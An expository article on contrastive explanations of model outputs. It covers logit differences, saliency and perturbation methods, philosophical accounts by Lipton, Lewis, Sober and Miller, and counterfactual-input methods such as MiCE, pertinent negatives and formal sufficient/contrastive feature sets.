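# Contrastive explanations of model outputs: why a model chose one answer rather than another

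## What it means to explain an output against an alternative

A contrastive explanation of a machine-learning model's output gives the reasons the model produced that output rather than a particular alternative. Researchers use such explanations for models that classify, write or translate text and models that transcribe speech, mostly to find out what in the input led the model to choose one output over the other. The idea comes from the philosophy of explanation, where Peter Lipton and others distinguished "why this rather than that?" from "why this?".

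Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, illustrate contrastive explanation with a short biography from BIOS, a collection of English biographies used to train models to guess a person's occupation. The biography describes a Dr. Ismaili, who has 25 years of experience, works with the Medical Center of Arlington, lists "Oral and Maxillofacial Surgery" among his specialties and speaks English. The researchers ask why he is labeled a dentist, why a dentist rather than an accountant, and why a dentist rather than a surgeon.

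A full answer to why the model chose "dentist" would have to list everything that counts towards that label to some degree, including the title, the medical center and the specialties, and the list has no obvious end. Nearly any medical detail can explain why the model chose "dentist" rather than "accountant". Most of those details can't explain why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon", because surgeons also have the title, work at medical centers and perform surgery, which leaves "Oral and Maxillofacial" as the explanation.

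The *target* is the model output to be explained, and the *foil* is the alternative it is compared with. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) uses these terms, while philosophers and Jacovi and colleagues call the target the "fact". The target need not be correct. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which examines language models' mistakes, the target is the wrong piece of text that the model wrote and the foil is the right one it could have written. Changing the foil can change the explanation even when the model, input and output stay the same (*Contrastive Projection*, 2026).

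### Logits, probabilities and tokens

A classifier works from a fixed list of possible answers, its classes. For each input it computes one raw score per class, the *logit*. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a function with the name *softmax* turns them into probabilities. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of them all. With $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ for its probability:

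$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier with only three classes reads Dr. Ismaili's biography and computes a logit of 3 for dentist, 2 for surgeon and 0 for accountant. (The numbers are invented.) The exponentials are about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which add up to about 28.5, and division gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Now take the ratio of dentist to surgeon. Both probabilities have the same 28.5 underneath, so it cancels and leaves 20.1 divided by 7.4, or about 2.7. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 1, which is also the dentist logit minus the surgeon logit. For any target $t$ and foil $f$:

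$$\log \frac{p_t}{p_f} = z_t - z_f$$

The right-hand side is the *logit difference*, which doesn't depend on the accountant logit. If that logit rises from 0 to 2.5, the probabilities become roughly 0.51 for dentist, 0.19 for surgeon and 0.31 for accountant. Dentist's probability falls by 0.20 even though its own logit hasn't changed, but the log of the ratio of dentist to surgeon is still exactly 1. The difference between the two probabilities would work less well as a measure, because it shrinks from 0.45 to 0.32 due to a class that isn't part of the question. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) point out the same cancellation in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, which traces why language models miscount the letters in a word. They score the right count by how far its logit exceeds those of its rivals, so a shift common to all the logits doesn't affect the score.

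Logits have no natural zero, so adding 1 to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as Heimersheim and Nanda note in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024). A dentist logit of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, but a lead of 1 over surgeon means that the model gives dentist about 2.7 times the probability of surgeon. That ratio doesn't depend on the other classes' logits or on where the scale starts, so a two-way comparison is well defined. Tan and colleagues analyse only errors in which the wrong output leads the right one by more than 1, partly because running a model at a different numerical precision can by itself shift logits by about 0.5.

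A *change* in the difference is harder to interpret. Suppose hiding a phrase of the biography moves the lead of dentist over surgeon from 1 to −1. The dentist logit may have dropped from 3 to 1, or the surgeon logit may have risen from 2 to 4. Both produce the same change in the difference, but they call for different explanations of the model's behavior. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this ambiguity and advise checking the individual scores as well.

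A language model is also a classifier. Its classes are *tokens*, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and there are usually tens of thousands of them. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a logit for every token, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The program uses the probabilities to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens at each step, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024).

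The identity above thus holds at each step separately, with a whole vocabulary in place of three occupations. A word that takes three tokens therefore involves three choices. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025), which describes a software library for explaining language models, treats each output token as a separate prediction, so a full explanation of a sentence is a grid with input tokens along one side and output tokens along the other.

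Heimersheim and Nanda give an example of what the subtraction removes. After a statement that John and Mary went to the store, a text breaks off at "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the sensible next word is "Mary". Part of the model's computation only establishes that a name comes next, and it raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" alike. Subtracting one logit from the other removes that part and leaves whatever favors "Mary" over "John".

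### Giving each part of the input a number

The logit difference measures how strongly a model preferred dentist to surgeon, but it doesn't show which words in the input were responsible. To locate them, researchers use *feature attribution*, a family of methods that score each part of the input by its influence on an output. The parts are words or tokens in a text and pixels or patches in a photograph. In a recording, they can be small regions of a spectrogram, which plots the sound's energy at each frequency over time. Coloring the input according to these scores produces a *saliency map*, or heatmap.

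The most direct way to get the numbers is *perturbation*, which means hiding or altering one part of the input, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. If the output doesn't change, that part had no measurable influence. Here is the invented classifier again, with two phrases hidden one at a time.

| Hidden phrase | Dentist logit | Surgeon logit | Accountant logit | Dentist minus surgeon | Dentist minus accountant |
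|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| "Medical Center" | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| "Oral and Maxillofacial" | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

Explaining the dentist logit alone gives "Medical Center" a score of 1 and "Oral and Maxillofacial" a score of 1.5, so both phrases look important. With surgeon as the foil, "Medical Center" scores zero because hiding it lowers both logits by the same amount. "Oral and Maxillofacial" still scores 1.5, and without it the model would answer "surgeon". With accountant as the foil, the scores are 1 and 1.5, the same as with no foil, because neither phrase affects the accountant logit. How much a contrast changes an explanation therefore depends on how much evidence the target and the foil share.

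The other basic method uses the *gradient* and doesn't hide any of the input. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and the gradient gives the rate at which a chosen logit, or a logit difference, would change with a tiny change in each number. To get a single score per token, one can take the overall size of these rates, which shows how sensitive the output is to the token but not in which direction. Alternatively, one can multiply each rate by its corresponding number and add up the products, which gives a positive or negative score. Poché and colleagues describe the gradient as what perturbation becomes when the perturbation is infinitely small.

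Perturbation needs a new run of the model for every part hidden, which takes a lot of computation for long inputs, whereas a single backward pass through the model yields the gradient for all tokens. Yin and Neubig add that erasing a token measures its effect directly, while a gradient only approximates it. The approximation can be poor when the evidence for an answer is already overwhelming, because a tiny change to one word then has almost no effect, though removing the word might have a large one. Ferrando and colleagues list this problem, called saturation, among the known faults of plain gradients, and later methods try to reduce it by averaging gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. A related method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, using rules that divide it among the inputs.

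Perturbation has a different weakness, because removing a word leaves an abnormal text and the model may react to the gap rather than to the loss of the word. Jacovi and colleagues reduce this problem by replacing words with a special mask symbol and using models trained on text containing such masks. Even so, Ferrando and colleagues report that popular attribution methods disagree about the same prediction, and a contrastive version of a method keeps any faults of the plain version.

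### Two claims for the contrast

Supporters prefer explanations with a foil because these offer more targeted insight into the model and mirror the way people reason. *The Unheard Alternative* (2025), which brought contrastive explanations to speech-to-text models, gives both reasons.

A contrastive explanation is meant to isolate what decided between two outputs. Yin and Neubig argue that this is useful for language models, where the next word must have the right part of speech, number, tense and meaning. A plain saliency map combines the evidence for all of these. If the foil has the same part of speech and tense as the target, the evidence for those should cancel, and the contrastive map should show what remains. Whether it does depends on the explanation's *faithfulness*, meaning how accurately it reflects what the model relied on. Subtracting one logit from the other removes anything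 that raises both equally, but it doesn't guarantee that the attribution method then identifies the right words.

A contrastive explanation may also add little to a plain one. Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023), in *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, compared the two kinds of explanation for models that label texts as positive or negative, and the two sets of scores correlated at above 0.99. They suggest this is because, with only two classes, evidence for one is already evidence against the other. Tan and colleagues studied language models on standard tests of mathematics, coding and instruction-following, and found the contrast informative for some errors and unhelpful for others.

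The second claim is that people understand contrastive explanations better, and Jacovi and colleagues give two arguments for it. First, a contrastive explanation can leave out everything the target and foil have in common, so there is less to take in. Second, people tend to read an explanation as answering some contrast, even if none is stated. Naming the foil keeps them from assuming the wrong one. Without it, a reader who sees a heatmap for "dentist" may think it shows why the model didn't choose "surgeon", when the highlighted words only separate dentists from accountants.

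Eberle and colleagues asked crowd workers to mark the words in 100 biographies that justified a medical occupation. The workers marked an average of about eight words when the question named no alternative occupation and about four when it did. In one surgeon's biography, they no longer marked "medical degree" and "Otolaryngology" when the question named an alternative. These results fit the claim that naming an alternative narrows an explanation, but they are weak evidence for it. The marks show how people justify a label they were given, which, as Eberle and colleagues stress, can differ from how they would have chosen it themselves.

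*Plausibility* is the agreement between an explanation and the evidence that people would point to. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a heatmap that highlights "Oral and Maxillofacial" would satisfy most readers who wonder why the classifier labeled Dr. Ismaili a dentist rather than a surgeon, even if the classifier had relied on some other word.

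## What the question "why this rather than that?" asks for

If "Oral and Maxillofacial" explains why the classifier chose dentist rather than surgeon but "Medical Center" doesn't, some rule must separate good answers to a contrastive question from bad ones. Philosophers proposed several such rules in the 1980s and early 1990s and tested them on illnesses, races and journeys, so in their examples the target is an event that happened and the foil is one that didn't.

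An event has far more causes than anyone would list in an explanation. Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, describes a car crash whose causes include an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver and the birth of the driver's grandmother. A foil, the "that" in "why this rather than that?", narrows down which causes are relevant. *Making a Difference*, by Lipton, illustrates this with a famine in India. Drought explains why the famine came this year rather than in a year without drought. It doesn't explain why famine struck India rather than another country with the same drought, but the Indian government's failure to store food might.

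Some targets and foils are *incompatible*, meaning they couldn't both have happened. Only one runner can win a race, so "Why did Johnson win rather than Christie?" has an incompatible foil. Others are *compatible*. Lipton asks why Smith rather than Jones contracted paresis, a brain disease that affects a small share of people with untreated syphilis and no one else. Both men could have contracted it. An ordinary classifier's labels are incompatible, since it gives each input only one. Compatible cases are still useful because they reveal faults that are harder to see when one outcome rules out the other.

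### Three accounts and four cases

The simplest account treats the contrast as a matter of wording. Temple (1988), in *The Contrast Theory of Why-Questions*, argued that contrastive and plain why-questions, properly understood, have equivalent readings. On this view, "why P rather than Q?" means "why is it true that P and not Q?" Lipton examines a version he calls the exclusion model, in which one explains the target (P) by itself and then points out that the foil (Q) couldn't have happened because the target did.

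Lewis requires the explanation to give a cause of the target that wouldn't have been a cause of the foil if the foil had happened instead. In 1979 he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford because Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. His liking for places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it doesn't explain the choice because it would equally have helped cause a trip to Oxford.

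Lipton looks for a difference between what actually happened in the target's case and in the foil's. He adapts the *method of difference*, a rule for discovering causes that John Stuart Mill published in 1843. Mill compares two instances that share every possible cause except one. If the effect occurs only in the instance with the extra factor, that factor is a cause. Lipton's *difference condition* is a rule for citing causes. To explain why P rather than Q, one must name a cause of P with no corresponding event in Q's case. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis, provided that Jones didn't have syphilis.

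Small changes to the stories show where the accounts differ. The second column of the table gives the intuitive answer, and the other columns give the answer each account implies.

| Cause cited | Does it explain the contrast? | Exclusion model | Lewis's test | Difference condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith's syphilis, when Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
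| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent none | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash's invitation, when Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The exclusion model fails for Smith and Jones because neither man's illness excluded the other's. It also fails when the outcomes are incompatible, because it gives the same explanation whatever the foil. Suppose the race took place at high altitude, where Johnson and Williams run especially well and Christie doesn't. The altitude may explain why Johnson won rather than Christie, but not why he won rather than Williams. But on the exclusion model, anything that explains Johnson's victory explains both contrasts, because his victory ruled out everyone else's.

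Sober's *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* gives a logical version of this objection that applies directly to classifiers. If the labels are mutually exclusive, "dentist and not surgeon" and "dentist and not accountant" are both true exactly when "dentist" is true. Explaining either conjunction is then the same as explaining the label, and the foil adds nothing to the explanation. Anyone who offers a plain saliency map for "dentist" as the reason the model didn't choose "surgeon" is relying on the exclusion model.

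Lewis's account handles the race correctly, since the altitude would have been a cause of Williams's winning but not of Christie's. It goes wrong when the target and foil each have their own cause of the same kind. If both Smith and Jones had syphilis, Smith's infection still caused his paresis and still wouldn't have caused Jones's, so it passes the test without explaining why Smith rather than Jones has paresis. The same is true of Monash's invitation when Oxford also invited Lewis. Lipton considers a repair that requires the cited cause to be of a *kind* that wouldn't have led to the foil. This correctly rules out Monash's invitation when both universities invited Lewis. But if only Monash invited him, and he goes only to universities that invite him, the repaired test rejects a good explanation, because going to Oxford would also have required an invitation.

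The difference condition gives the right answer in all four cases, because it depends on whether Jones actually had syphilis and whether Oxford actually wrote.

### What counts as a corresponding event

Lipton admits several gaps in his account. He has no definition of a "corresponding" event. Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that absence doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. People can usually tell which absence is relevant, but Lipton would like a principle. He also leaves open how broadly one may describe the kind of cause, and whether the absent event must be one that would have helped bring about the foil. Real cases also seldom differ in only one respect. The winner of a race may have trained harder and slept worse than the loser, and the condition doesn't settle how to treat differences that work against each other.

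The difficulty most relevant to models arises when there is only one actual case. The mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell because the temperature rose. The rise in temperature clearly made the difference, but there is no second thermometer from which a corresponding event is missing. Similarly, when a particle passing through a field swerves rather than going straight, the foil is what the same particle would have done without the field. The condition applies straightforwardly only where there are two actual cases, as with Smith and Jones. Mill had met the same limit in his own method of difference. He considered how anyone could show that the earth makes a pendulum swing, given that nobody can observe a pendulum with the earth taken away. The method can't be applied without that negative instance, so Mill concluded that another method was needed.

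Sober argues that the difference condition isn't even necessary. If a coin heavily weighted towards heads lands heads, its bias explains why it landed heads rather than tails. The bias is a single cause that favors one outcome over the other, and there is no second history to compare. Lipton's altitude example also has a single cause favoring one outcome, because Christie ran at the same altitude as Johnson. Sober instead requires the cited factor to cause the target, prevent the foil, and make the target more probable than the foil. The factor can be a shared cause, like the coin's bias, or a pair of separate causes, like Smith's infection and Jones's lack of one.

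For the thermometer, Lipton suggests adding a counterfactual, a claim about what would have been the case if something had been different. The ideal comparison would be between Smith and Smith himself in a world where he didn't contract paresis. Nobody can observe that world, so Lipton regards Jones, a similar man in this one, as a stand-in. But this counterfactual runs backwards in time, from a different outcome to different causes, and such claims are vague. If Johnson had lost, it might have been because he trained less or because any one of his rivals trained more.

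A foil makes the question more definite by narrowing the imagined outcome, for example from Johnson losing to Johnson losing to Christie. When the foil comes from a second actual case, it also holds part of the past fixed, namely whatever Smith and Jones have in common.

### Whether every explanation has a foil

Some philosophers, the contrastivists, hold that to explain something is always to say why it happened rather than something else (the foil), even if nobody states the foil. Gijsbers (2018), in *Reconciling Contrastive and Non-contrastive Explanation*, discusses the main objection. Someone who sees a sample of copper burn green can ask why it did so without having any other color in mind. The contrastivist can reply that the question still contrasts green with the other colors. But the questioner might insist on knowing simply why there is a green flame here, and reject every foil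 offered, whether another color, another green object or no flame at all. The contrastivist can then propose "rather than there not being a green flame here", but this foil doesn't narrow the question, so it hardly counts as a contrast.

Gijsbers replies that a question with no limit asks for everything that made a difference to whether there was a green flame, back through its whole causal history. Nobody can give such an explanation, so people give parts of it, and a foil specifies which part the questioner wants.

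The same idea also answers an opposite argument, which Gijsbers takes from Lipton's later work. Lipton imagines seeing the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he saw *Jumpers* rather than *Candide*, but not why he saw *Jumpers*, because it leaves open why he went out at all. This is a problem for Temple's view that explaining a contrast includes explaining the target, since here the contrast is easier to explain than the target alone. The problem disappears if the contrastive explanation is part of the full one.

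One way to mark out the part comes from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. He explains the target on the assumption that either the target or the foil happened. For a classifier this assumption has an exact form, because the target's probability, given that the output is one of the two, depends only on the logit difference:

$$\frac{p_t}{p_t + p_f} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_t - z_f)}}$$

In the invented example, where dentist leads surgeon by 1, the resulting probability is about 0.73. Hitchcock counts a factor as relevant if it changes this probability. Sober objects that such a factor changes the foil's probability too, so passing the test doesn't show that the factor favors the target. A phrase that lowered dentist's share from 0.8 to 0.73 would pass, even though it counted against dentist. A signed attribution score can distinguish factors that favor the target from those that count against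 it.

### The difference condition as a formal definition

In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller (2018) restates the difference condition using *structural causal models*. Such a model consists of variables and functions that compute some of the variables from others. To represent an intervention in the model, one sets a variable to a chosen value, ignores the function that would normally determine it, and recomputes the variables that depend on it.

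Miller's example is an imaginary program that identifies insects and spiders from five features. It answers "bee" for an animal with six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. It answers "fly" for an animal with the same legs and eyes but no stinger and only two wings. If the features match nothing on its list, it answers "unknown". Miller models how the program decides, so in the model the features cause the answer, even though in nature an animal's genes cause its features.

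Miller takes his notion of cause from the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, the value of a feature is a cause of the answer if changing it, with other variables held at their actual values, would change the answer. Having six legs is a cause of "bee", because with five legs the answer would be "unknown". A *contrastive* cause is a pair of values for the same variable or variables, such as four wings and two wings, that meets these conditions:

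- The first value is at least part of a cause of the target in the actual situation.
- The foil is false in that situation.
- The second value is at least part of a cause of the foil in some other situation that the model allows.
- The two values have nothing in common.
- Adding further variables would break one of the other conditions.

The explanation leaves out the six legs, because a fly also has six, and keeps the stinger and the number of wings. Miller proves that giving all the variables in the contrastive causes their second values makes the foil true and the target false. In his example, both changes are needed, because a bee with four wings but no stinger matches nothing on the list and the program outputs "unknown".

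This definition fills two of the gaps in Lipton's account. The corresponding event is now another value of the same variable, and it must be one that would have contributed to the foil. The explanation of Lewis's trip therefore includes the fact that Oxford didn't invite him, but not the fact that Cambridge didn't, because only an invitation from Oxford would have helped cause him to go to Oxford. But someone still has to choose the variables. For a text they might be letters, words or phrases, and the definition gives no reason to prefer any of these.

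Miller also distinguishes counterfactual questions from bi-factual ones. A *counterfactual* question concerns one situation and a hypothetical foil, such as why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly" for this image. A *bi-factual* question concerns two situations that both occurred, such as why it answered "bee" for this image but "fly" for that one. The bi-factual question is simpler to define because the second set of values comes from a real image, not a hypothetical situation. Miller cites a study of intensive care in which some clinicians wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis, which is a request for a bi-factual explanation. The two situations can also involve the same input and two versions of a model, in which case the explanation may lie in the functions that changed.

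Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, had made a related distinction. On his analysis, the case of Smith and Jones involves two questions, why Smith fell ill and why Jones didn't, and we answer both by applying the same generalization about syphilis twice. The choice between eating an apple and throwing it away involves only one question. If he is right, the difference condition suits Smith and Jones well because there are two outcomes to explain, and we should expect it to have trouble with the thermometer.

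### One input and two outputs

Dr. Ismaili's biography resembles the thermometer example because there is one text with one label, and no second case in which the model chose "surgeon". The text is also a common cause of both logits, like the bias of Sober's coin. A biography that the classifier labeled "surgeon" could serve as the second case, but two real biographies differ in name, city, length and much else, which brings back the problem of multiple differences.

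A model does allow a comparison that was impossible for Smith. Anyone with access to it can run it again on the same input with one thing changed. Lipton's ideal comparison, between a case and itself, becomes an ordinary experiment. The experiment also avoids the vagueness of reasoning backwards from an outcome to its causes, because one changes the input and observes what happens to the output. (Searching instead for a change that produces the foil yields a counterfactual input, which is a different kind of explanation.)

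Perturbation carries out this experiment on the input. Hiding "Oral and Maxillofacial" switches the invented classifier from "dentist" to "surgeon" while the rest of the text stays the same. The two runs therefore satisfy Mill's method of difference, and the hidden phrase plays the role of the missing corresponding event. The gradient makes the same comparison for a tiny change to the input.

Other methods intervene on the model's internal state. In activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda describe, a researcher runs the model on two texts. For example, one text should continue with "Mary", and the other, with the names exchanged, should continue with "John". The researcher then copies part of the internal state from one run into the other and measures how the logit difference changes. Here the corresponding event is the state of the same component in the other run. Both runs actually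 occur, as in Miller's bi-factual question, but the researcher can test their internal differences one at a time.

Miller's definition of contrastive causes is stricter than the test for an attribution score, because his causes must together turn the target into the foil. A phrase gets a contrastive score whenever hiding it changes the logit difference, even if the lead for "dentist" only falls from 1 to 0.8 and the label stays the same. Words with high scores have contributed to the choice, but removing them all would not necessarily produce the foil. The model might give a third answer, as Miller's program does for a bee without a stinger.

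The score also depends on what replaces the phrase. Gijsbers argues that an explanation takes the form "A rather than B, because C rather than D". "Because he was hungry" can explain why Adam ate an apple rather than leaving it, if it means that he was hungry rather than not hungry. To explain why Adam rather than someone else ate it, the same words must mean that Adam rather than someone else was hungry.

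A saliency map shows C, the highlighted words, but usually not D, which depends on how the method alters the input. For example, a method could replace "Oral and Maxillofacial" with a blank or with "Cardiothoracic". Using a blank tests whether the phrase supported dentist more than surgeon. Using "Cardiothoracic" also adds evidence for surgeon, which makes it closer to Miller's pair of values. The two replacements can therefore give the same phrase different scores.

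When an output depends partly on chance, the input may not explain why that output occurred rather than another. Lewis holds that nothing explains why a chance process produced one outcome rather than another, whatever their probabilities, because the history leading up to either would have been the same. Sober allows an explanation when the outcome was the more probable of the two, as with heads from the weighted coin, but not otherwise. Programs that run language models often draw the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. Suppose a model gives "dentist" a probability of 0.71 and "surgeon" 0.26, and the draw produces "surgeon". On either view, nothing in the text explains why the program wrote "surgeon" rather than "dentist", though the text can still explain why the model gave "dentist" the higher probability.

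## Comparing two outputs and changing the input

Researchers use "contrastive explanation" for answers to two questions. The first is which parts of the input led the model to favor the target over the foil, and it can be answered by attributing the logit difference to those parts. The second is what change to the input would make the model output the foil. The changed version is called a *counterfactual input*. *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025), which explains why a model classifies an image as a teapot rather than a vase, lists methods of both kinds as earlier work on the same problem.

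The two questions can have different answers. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two rules for seabirds. A bird counts as a pelican if it has a pouch under its beak. It counts as a seagull if it has no pouch, is smaller than a meter, and has either a grey wing or both a white body and webbed feet. The second column of the table describes a bird that the rules label "pelican".

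| Feature | This bird | After the smallest change to "seagull" | Shortest reason for "seagull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak pouch | Yes | No | No |
| Smaller than a meter | No | Yes | Yes |
| White body | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Webbed feet | Yes | Yes | Not needed |
| Grey wing | No | No | Yes |

The smallest change that turns the label from "pelican" to "seagull" removes the pouch and makes the bird small. Its white body and webbed feet already suit a seagull. Comparing the shortest reasons for the two labels picks out different features. The pouch alone is the reason for "pelican", while the shortest reason for "seagull" includes a grey wing, because one condition on the wing replaces two on the body and feet. Anyone who used that comparison as instructions would change the wing unnecessarily. Reading the smallest change as the reason for the label would also be a mistake, because it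 would suggest that the bird's size helped make it a pelican, when the pouch was enough.

A saliency map also can't show what is missing from the input, because it only scores the parts that are there. Adding "Cardiothoracic" to Dr. Ismaili's biography might change the model's answer from "dentist" to "surgeon" without changing any of the existing words.

### Editing a text until the model gives the foil

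*Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) rewrites text to find counterfactual inputs. In one example, a letter promises to meet Ann at the train station, and a model answers that Ann will travel by train. To explain why the model didn't answer "on foot", MiCE rewrites the promise so that the writer will meet Ann at "your home on foot", and the model then answers "on foot".

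MiCE uses two models. The *predictor* is the model to be explained. The *editor* is T5, a language model that can fill gaps in a text. MiCE first trains the editor to fill gaps in a way that suits a given label:

1. Take a text and its label from the predictor's training data.
2. Use the gradient to find the tokens that most affect the label's logit, and blank out between 20% and 55% of the text, starting with those tokens.
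3. Put the label in front of the text and train the editor to restore the missing words.

It then searches for an edit that produces the foil:

1. Blank out the most influential tokens of the input, put the foil in front, and have the editor write 15 versions.
2. Run the predictor on every version.
3. Repeat with larger or smaller gaps, up to 55% of the text, to find a small gap that is enough.
4. If no version produces the foil, keep the three that make it most probable and edit those again, for at most three rounds.

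Ross and colleagues tested MiCE on film reviews with positive or negative labels, newsgroup posts on six topics, and multiple-choice reading questions. The foil was always the predictor's second most probable answer. MiCE found an edit that produced the foil for all the reviews, 99% of the posts and 92% of the questions. Ross and colleagues call this share the flip rate, a term with a different meaning in work on speech models. On average, the edits changed 17% of the words in a review, 26% in a post and 33% in a reading passage. The edited texts were about as predictable to a separate language model as the originals, so the predictor was probably not just reacting to garbled text. When the editor was not given labels, the average edit to a review grew to 37% of the words.

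For 76 of the reviews, people had also written edits that changed the predictor's answer. These edits altered slightly fewer words than MiCE's (15% against 18%), but MiCE altered only about 30% of the words that people had altered. Quite different edits to a text can therefore lead to the same foil, and showing one doesn't rule out the others.

MiCE's edits can reveal cues that a predictor relies on but a person wouldn't think to test. One enthusiastic review ended with the rating "7/10". MiCE changed this to "4/10", and the predictor labeled the review negative even though the text was still full of praise. Ross and colleagues examined 902 short edits and found that MiCE replaced numerical ratings far more often than their frequency in the reviews would suggest. The predictor had apparently learned to rely on the score, sometimes more than on the rest of the review.

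Despite its name, MiCE doesn't guarantee a minimal edit. Proving that an edit is minimal would require checking that no smaller subset of its changes produces the foil, and a set of 20 changes has more than a million subsets. Even without this check, MiCE took about 15 seconds to edit a review of about 230 tokens.

### Features that must be absent

A cough, a cold and a fever could indicate either flu or pneumonia, but the absence of chills and sputum points to flu. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) borrows the medical term *pertinent negative* for a feature whose absence keeps a classification from changing. The paper pairs it with the *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to produce the same label. In one image of a handwritten 3, the pertinent negative is a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn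 the 3 into a 5 if added.

To find it, their method looks for a small addition $\delta$ to the blank part of an image $x$. With $t$ for the target and $z_i$ for the logit of class $i$, it minimizes

$$c\,\max\Big\{z_t(x+\delta)-\max_{i\neq t}z_i(x+\delta),\,-\kappa\Big\}+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\|x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term is the target's lead over its strongest rival, and it falls until the rival leads by a margin $\kappa$. The next two terms penalize large additions and push most pixels of $\delta$ to exactly zero. AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unusual images badly, so the last term favors additions that look like real handwriting. The constants $c$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the relative weights of the terms.

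The search starts with no addition. At each step it uses the gradient to adjust the pixels so that the total falls, sets very small values to zero, and keeps the rest within the permitted range. It takes 1,000 steps for each of nine values of $c$, making $c$ ten times larger whenever the label hasn't changed. It then returns the best addition that did change the label. A similar search through the existing parts of the image finds the pertinent positive.

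On three datasets, the additions changed the label every time, but this isn't strong evidence that they are good explanations, since the search keeps only additions that succeed. In a more informative test, Dhurandhar and colleagues trained a network to label invoices as low, medium or high risk and showed specialists the explanations for 45 of them. The specialists accepted the pertinent negatives for about 95% of the invoices, though their agreement measures how plausible the explanations are rather than how faithful they are to the network.

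For one medium-risk invoice, the search found that high risk was closer than low risk, so it reported that the vendor was not on any list of forbidden parties. This doesn't explain why the invoice was medium rather than low risk. The method chose high risk as the foil because the inner maximum in the formula selects the strongest rival. To search for a particular foil $f$, one could replace the target's lead with $\max_{i\neq f}z_i-z_f$, which becomes negative only when the foil leads every other class.

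Pertinent negatives also allow only additions. No addition can turn the pelican into a seagull, because the pouch must be removed. Someone must decide what counts as absent. In the digit images it is the black background, but for color photographs, which have no obvious blank value, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest using the most common pixel value.

### Sufficient sets and contrastive sets

MiCE and the search for pertinent negatives can miss a smaller change than the one they find. Formal methods avoid this by translating the model into logic or equations and passing it to a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting certain conditions or proves that none exists. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) uses this approach to define two kinds of explanation.

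A *sufficient explanation* (they call it abductive) is a set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take. A formal *contrastive explanation* is a set of features that, if free to change while all the others stay fixed, allows a different output. Let $v$ be the actual input, $\kappa(x)$ the class the model gives to an input $x$, and $t$ the target. A set $S$ is sufficient, and a set $C$ contrastive, if

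$$\forall x:\ \big(x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S\big)\Rightarrow \kappa(x)=t$$

$$\exists x:\ \big(x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\notin C\big)\ \text{and}\ \kappa(x)\neq t$$

Both kinds of set must also be minimal, meaning that no feature can be dropped. Minimal sets can still differ in size.

Suppose a lender's program approves a loan if the applicant has a high income and either no debt or a guarantor. One applicant has all three.

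| Set of features | Guarantees approval if held fixed? | Allows refusal if free to change? |
|---|---|---|
| Income | No | **Yes** |
| No debt | No | No |
| Guarantor | No | No |
| Income, no debt | **Yes** | Yes |
| Income, guarantor | **Yes** | Yes |
| No debt, guarantor | No | **Yes** |
| All three | Yes | Yes |

The minimal sets are in bold. The sufficient ones are {income, no debt} and {income, guarantor}, and the contrastive ones are {income} and {no debt, guarantor}. Perturbing one feature at a time would miss {no debt, guarantor}. Removing only the guarantor or adding only a debt doesn't change the decision, so both features would score zero, even though making both changes leads to refusal.

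The contrastive sets determine the sufficient sets, and vice versa. One set *hits* another if they share at least one member. A set that hits both contrastive sets, {income} and {no debt, guarantor}, must contain income and at least one of no debt and guarantor. The minimal such sets are {income, no debt} and {income, guarantor}, which are exactly the sufficient sets. Conversely, a set that hits both sufficient sets must contain either income or both no debt and guarantor, so the minimal ones are the two contrastive sets.

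Ignatiev and colleagues prove that this always holds, building on Raymond Reiter's 1987 theory of fault diagnosis. If a sufficient set had no feature in common with some contrastive set, one could change the output by altering only features outside the sufficient set, so it would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive set, the features outside it don't contain any contrastive set. Changing them can't alter the output, so the set is sufficient.

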